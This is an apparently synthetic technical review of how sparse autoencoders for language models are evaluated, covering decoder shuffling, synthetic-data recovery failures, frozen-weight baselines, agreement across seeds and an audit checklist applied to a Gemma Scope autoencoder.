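Shuffling the decoder showed that the two probing tests and automated interpretability can't detect a wrong decoder direction, because they use only the latents' outputs. Anyone who plans to steer a model needs a test that involves the decoder. RAVEL is the best candidate because it has little noise and its score fell sharply after shuffling, but how its score relates to the correct features is still unknown.

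### BatchTopK's failure on synthetic data

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* argues more broadly that autoencoders can pass the usual tests without finding any features. Its synthetic data has 3,200 features with random directions in 100 dimensions. The features fire independently, with an average of 20 active on each input. The autoencoders also have 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so a wrong width or L0 can't explain the results.

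When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67 percent of the variance. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. By this measure, BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. When some features were much more common than others, BatchTopK recovered 297 and JumpReLU recovered 225, nearly all of them among the most common.

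This data has unusually many features per dimension. By a rough calculation, even if every latent's encoder and decoder directions were exactly right, interference would make about 13 of the 20 latents that fire on a typical input fire for features that are absent. In the benchmark of Tang and colleagues, which has 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, BatchTopK recovered about 85 percent of the features. But crowding is not the whole explanation, because TopK learned the directions from the same data, and the TopK autoencoders of Choi and colleagues failed on data with half as many features per dimension.

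The appendix to *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* repeats the comparison on SynthSAEBench, whose features are correlated and hierarchical. At an L0 of 20, the average best cosine between features and latents was 0.64 for TopK, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. However, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found that Matryoshka autoencoders recovered features best on the same benchmark. Every autoencoder in Chanin's set, including the BatchTopK ones, had an MCC of at least 0.56.

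The two sets of results use different scores, so their values are not directly comparable, but they also rank Matryoshka in opposite ways, which may be due to tuning. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reused the hyperparameters from its own synthetic data, whereas Chanin followed settings recommended for SynthSAEBench. Until someone varies these settings one at a time, the failure is evidence only that BatchTopK can go badly wrong unnoticed.

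### Baselines with frozen weights

A language model has no known features to compare with, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares trained autoencoders with three versions that can learn less:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random initial directions, and only the encoder learns.
- The soft-frozen decoder can learn, but each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
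- The frozen encoder keeps its random directions, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

If training finds real features, a fully trained autoencoder should do much better than all three. These are the results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
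| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

On automated interpretability, the soft-frozen autoencoder scored 0.88 and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30 percent of latents scored above 0.7.

The best baseline on each measure usually comes close to the trained autoencoder, but the best baseline varies by measure, and none matches the trained autoencoder on all of them. Across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-latent probing and 20 of 30 for RAVEL. Each version had only three runs, so a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two versions are equally good.

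The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 along a learned feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. By the appendix's calculation, such a decoder has almost no chance of matching an arbitrary feature exactly, but it can still learn a good deal about the feature. A stricter limit of 0.95 reduces the possible learned component to 0.31. With that limit, the one-latent probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the RAVEL score from 0.728 to 0.681, which is better evidence that these scores do not require accurate directions.

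On RAVEL, every version scored between 0.48 and 0.54 on layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and on Llama, about what an edit that does nothing would score. One frozen-decoder autoencoder on Llama scored 0.485 even though it explained none of the variance. Only the layer 12 results varied enough to distinguish good edits from useless ones.

The frozen decoder's good probing scores are less surprising given Chanin's shuffling experiment, because probing does not use the decoder and the encoder was fully trained. When Chanin replaced the encoder with random weights and adjusted the threshold to keep the same L0, sparse probing with five latents fell from 0.858 to 0.744 and automated interpretability from 0.790 to 0.694. Training the encoder therefore improves both scores, but random directions can still score 0.74 on sparse probing.

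*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also tested frozen versions of TopK and found them competitive on Gemma-2-2B. It concludes that TopK's success on synthetic data was an artefact of the simplified data. This conclusion is too strong, because the paper itself argues that these tests do not measure feature recovery. TopK might recover more features than BatchTopK on a language model without scoring better on these tests.

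*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, their interpretability and reconstruction scores were similar to those of autoencoders trained on ordinary, trained models. A high average interpretability score therefore does not by itself show that the latents reflect anything the language model has learned.

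### Comparing runs from different random seeds

If an autoencoder finds features that exist in the language model, a second run with different random initial weights should find many of the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this as follows:

1. Train two autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights.
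2. Find the one-to-one pairing of latents with the highest total cosine between encoder directions. Do the same for decoder directions.
3. Count a latent as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7.

Two autoencoder training runs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M shared 42 percent of their latents, and two with 131,072 latents each on Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 percent of the latents in a typical run had no match in any other run. Many of the unmatched latents had good descriptions, so one run probably misses concepts that another would find.

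Agreement fell as the dictionary got wider or k increased, and rose with longer training. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on smaller samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, the share of strictly matched latents was 2 percent with 5 million tokens, 17 percent with 25 million and 29 percent with 50 million. Reconstruction with the smaller samples was already close to that of the full run, so a good reconstruction score can't show that training has settled on stable latents.

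In their comparison, Ghosh and colleagues vary the amount of data, not the seed. In two of their three example pairs, the matched latents have the same index in both autoencoders. This would be very unlikely by chance, so the runs probably started from the same weights. If they did, runs with different seeds might agree less.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) found more stability in two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70 percent of the features in autoencoders with 4,096 latents also appeared in every larger one, up to 131,072 latents. Autoencoders trained on different data sets shared 26 to 59 percent of their features. According to the paper's theory, a small dictionary learns the most common features first and a larger one keeps them. The theory may be compatible with the lower figures from Paulo and Belrose, whose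 wide dictionaries contain many rare latents. Finding a match for one latent among 131,072 candidates is also easier than pairing off two whole dictionaries.

Agreement between seeds does not prove that the shared latents are correct. Ghosh and colleagues prove that two runs will converge to the same latents if they have the same objective and enough data, training approaches the lowest loss, and all solutions with the lowest loss contain the same latents. None of these conditions requires the latents to match the language model's features.

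Hedging is a simple example of a degenerate solution that would recur across seeds. When one latent has to cover both a parent feature and its child, a direction that mixes the two gives the lowest error, so every successful run would find it. Absorption can recur for the same reason. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained with the old L1 recipe agreed across seeds more than TopK autoencoders did, yet L1 autoencoders recovered no features in Tang and colleagues' benchmark.

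Researchers can also raise the agreement rate by shrinking the dictionary. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on squared weights to TopK autoencoders for Pythia-70M. The shared fraction of live latents rose from under 2 percent to about 35 percent, but about 90 percent of the latents died. At a k of 40, 1,699 of 16,384 latents remained live, so the number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to about 600.

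Jedryszek and Crook also report that steering succeeded in 13.0 percent of attempts with the penalty, about twice the 6.3 percent without it. These rates cover only latents with a valid description. All 300 latents sampled without the penalty had one, compared with only 185 of the 300 sampled with it. Counting the other 115 as failures lowers the rate with the penalty to 8 percent. The average interpretability score did not change.

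Autoencoders trained with different seeds can disagree without either being wrong. If the language model has more features than the autoencoder has latents, two runs can learn different correct subsets. A group of latents, such as dense latents, can also span the same subspace across runs while their individual directions vary. A latent with no match in another run may still be useful for a particular task, but the missing match is a reason not to treat it as a basic unit of the language model.

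### An audit in order of cost

The checks below start with those that need only the finished autoencoder. Times for the benchmark tests are Chanin's, on one H100 graphics processor.

| Check | Cost | Warning sign | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance and loss recovered | 5 to 15 minutes | Much lower than for similar autoencoders | Whether any latent is correct |
| Firing frequencies | One pass over a large text sample | Many dead latents, or many firings from dense ones | Whether a dense latent is a real feature |
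| sae-probes, repeated with a random encoder | 5 to 15 minutes each, with saved activations | Little advantage over the random encoder | Wrong decoder directions or excess firing |
| RAVEL, repeated with a shuffled decoder | 20 to 40 minutes each | A score near 0.5, or little change after shuffling | Whether each direction is a feature |
| Absorption rate and precision | About an hour on an RTX 3090 | High absorption, or low absorption with poor precision | Absorption of concepts other than spelling |
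| Labelled examples of the concept under study | Mainly the time to label them | Recall or precision far below a linear probe's | Anything about other latents |
| Decoder cosine similarity at several L0 values | Several training runs | An L0 well below the elbow | Whether a particular latent is correct |
| Three frozen baselines | About 12 hours each on an A100 for 500 million tokens | A baseline with the same score | That the trained latents are wrong |
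| A second random seed | One full training run | No match for an important latent | That a matched latent is correct |
| Hedging degree | Two further training runs | A higher value than for similar autoencoders | Mixing caused by a low L0 |

The table leaves out SCR and TPP because of their results in the audit. It also leaves out automated interpretability, which helps find latents to examine but gives high scores to soft-frozen autoencoders and to autoencoders trained on random models.

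A researcher who needs only one latent can skip the other checks and test it on labelled examples. These should include examples where the latent does not activate, since absorption would show up there. A linear probe trained on the same labels shows how much of the relevant information in the activations the latent misses. If the probe performs much better and the researcher only needs detection, they can use the probe instead.

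Training the frozen baselines and the second-seed autoencoder requires the original training recipe. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* recommends training the baselines on the same data with the same hyperparameters, then comparing them with the finished autoencoder on each test separately. Both checks are mainly useful to someone proposing a new design or making claims about a whole dictionary.

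### The audit applied to a Gemma Scope autoencoder

Chanin's audit includes a JumpReLU autoencoder from Gemma Scope for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 latents and an L0 of about 125. Chanin ran a shortened set of tests on the original and degraded versions, so the scores in this table are not comparable with full SAEBench results.

| Check | Figure in Chanin's audit | Other relevant evidence |
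|---|---|---|
| Explained variance and loss recovered | None | None needed to judge the latents |
| Firing frequencies | None | Sun and colleagues found dense opposite pairs at this layer and width |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.881, or 0.745 with a random encoder | Supervised probes usually do better than latents |
| RAVEL | 0.697, or 0.290 with a shuffled decoder | No test against known features |
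| Absorption rate | None | Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every Gemma Scope autoencoder they tested |
| Decoder cosine similarity | None | BatchTopK sweeps at this layer suggested an L0 of 200 to 250, with twice as many latents |
| Frozen baselines | None | At this layer, a wider JumpReLU autoencoder scored 0.704 on one-latent probing and its frozen-decoder version 0.702 |
| Second seed | None | All Gemma Scope autoencoders started from the same seed |
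| Hedging degree | None | Hedging was still measurable at 65,536 latents |

The probing result shows that the encoder has learned more about the labelled concepts than a random encoder, and the RAVEL result shows that edits depend on the right pairing of encoder and decoder directions. These results justify using the autoencoder to look for candidate latents, but not trusting any one of them as a complete detector, since absorption is likely and the audit did not measure it.

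The L0 of 125 is weaker evidence of a problem than it may seem, because a dictionary with half as many latents represents fewer features and should need a lower L0 than the sweeps suggested. Nobody knows how much lower, and finding out would take new training runs at several L0 values.

Comparing seeds also requires training another autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope began with the same random seed. Two of them may therefore agree partly because they had the same starting weights, so comparisons within the collection are a poor substitute for an independent run.
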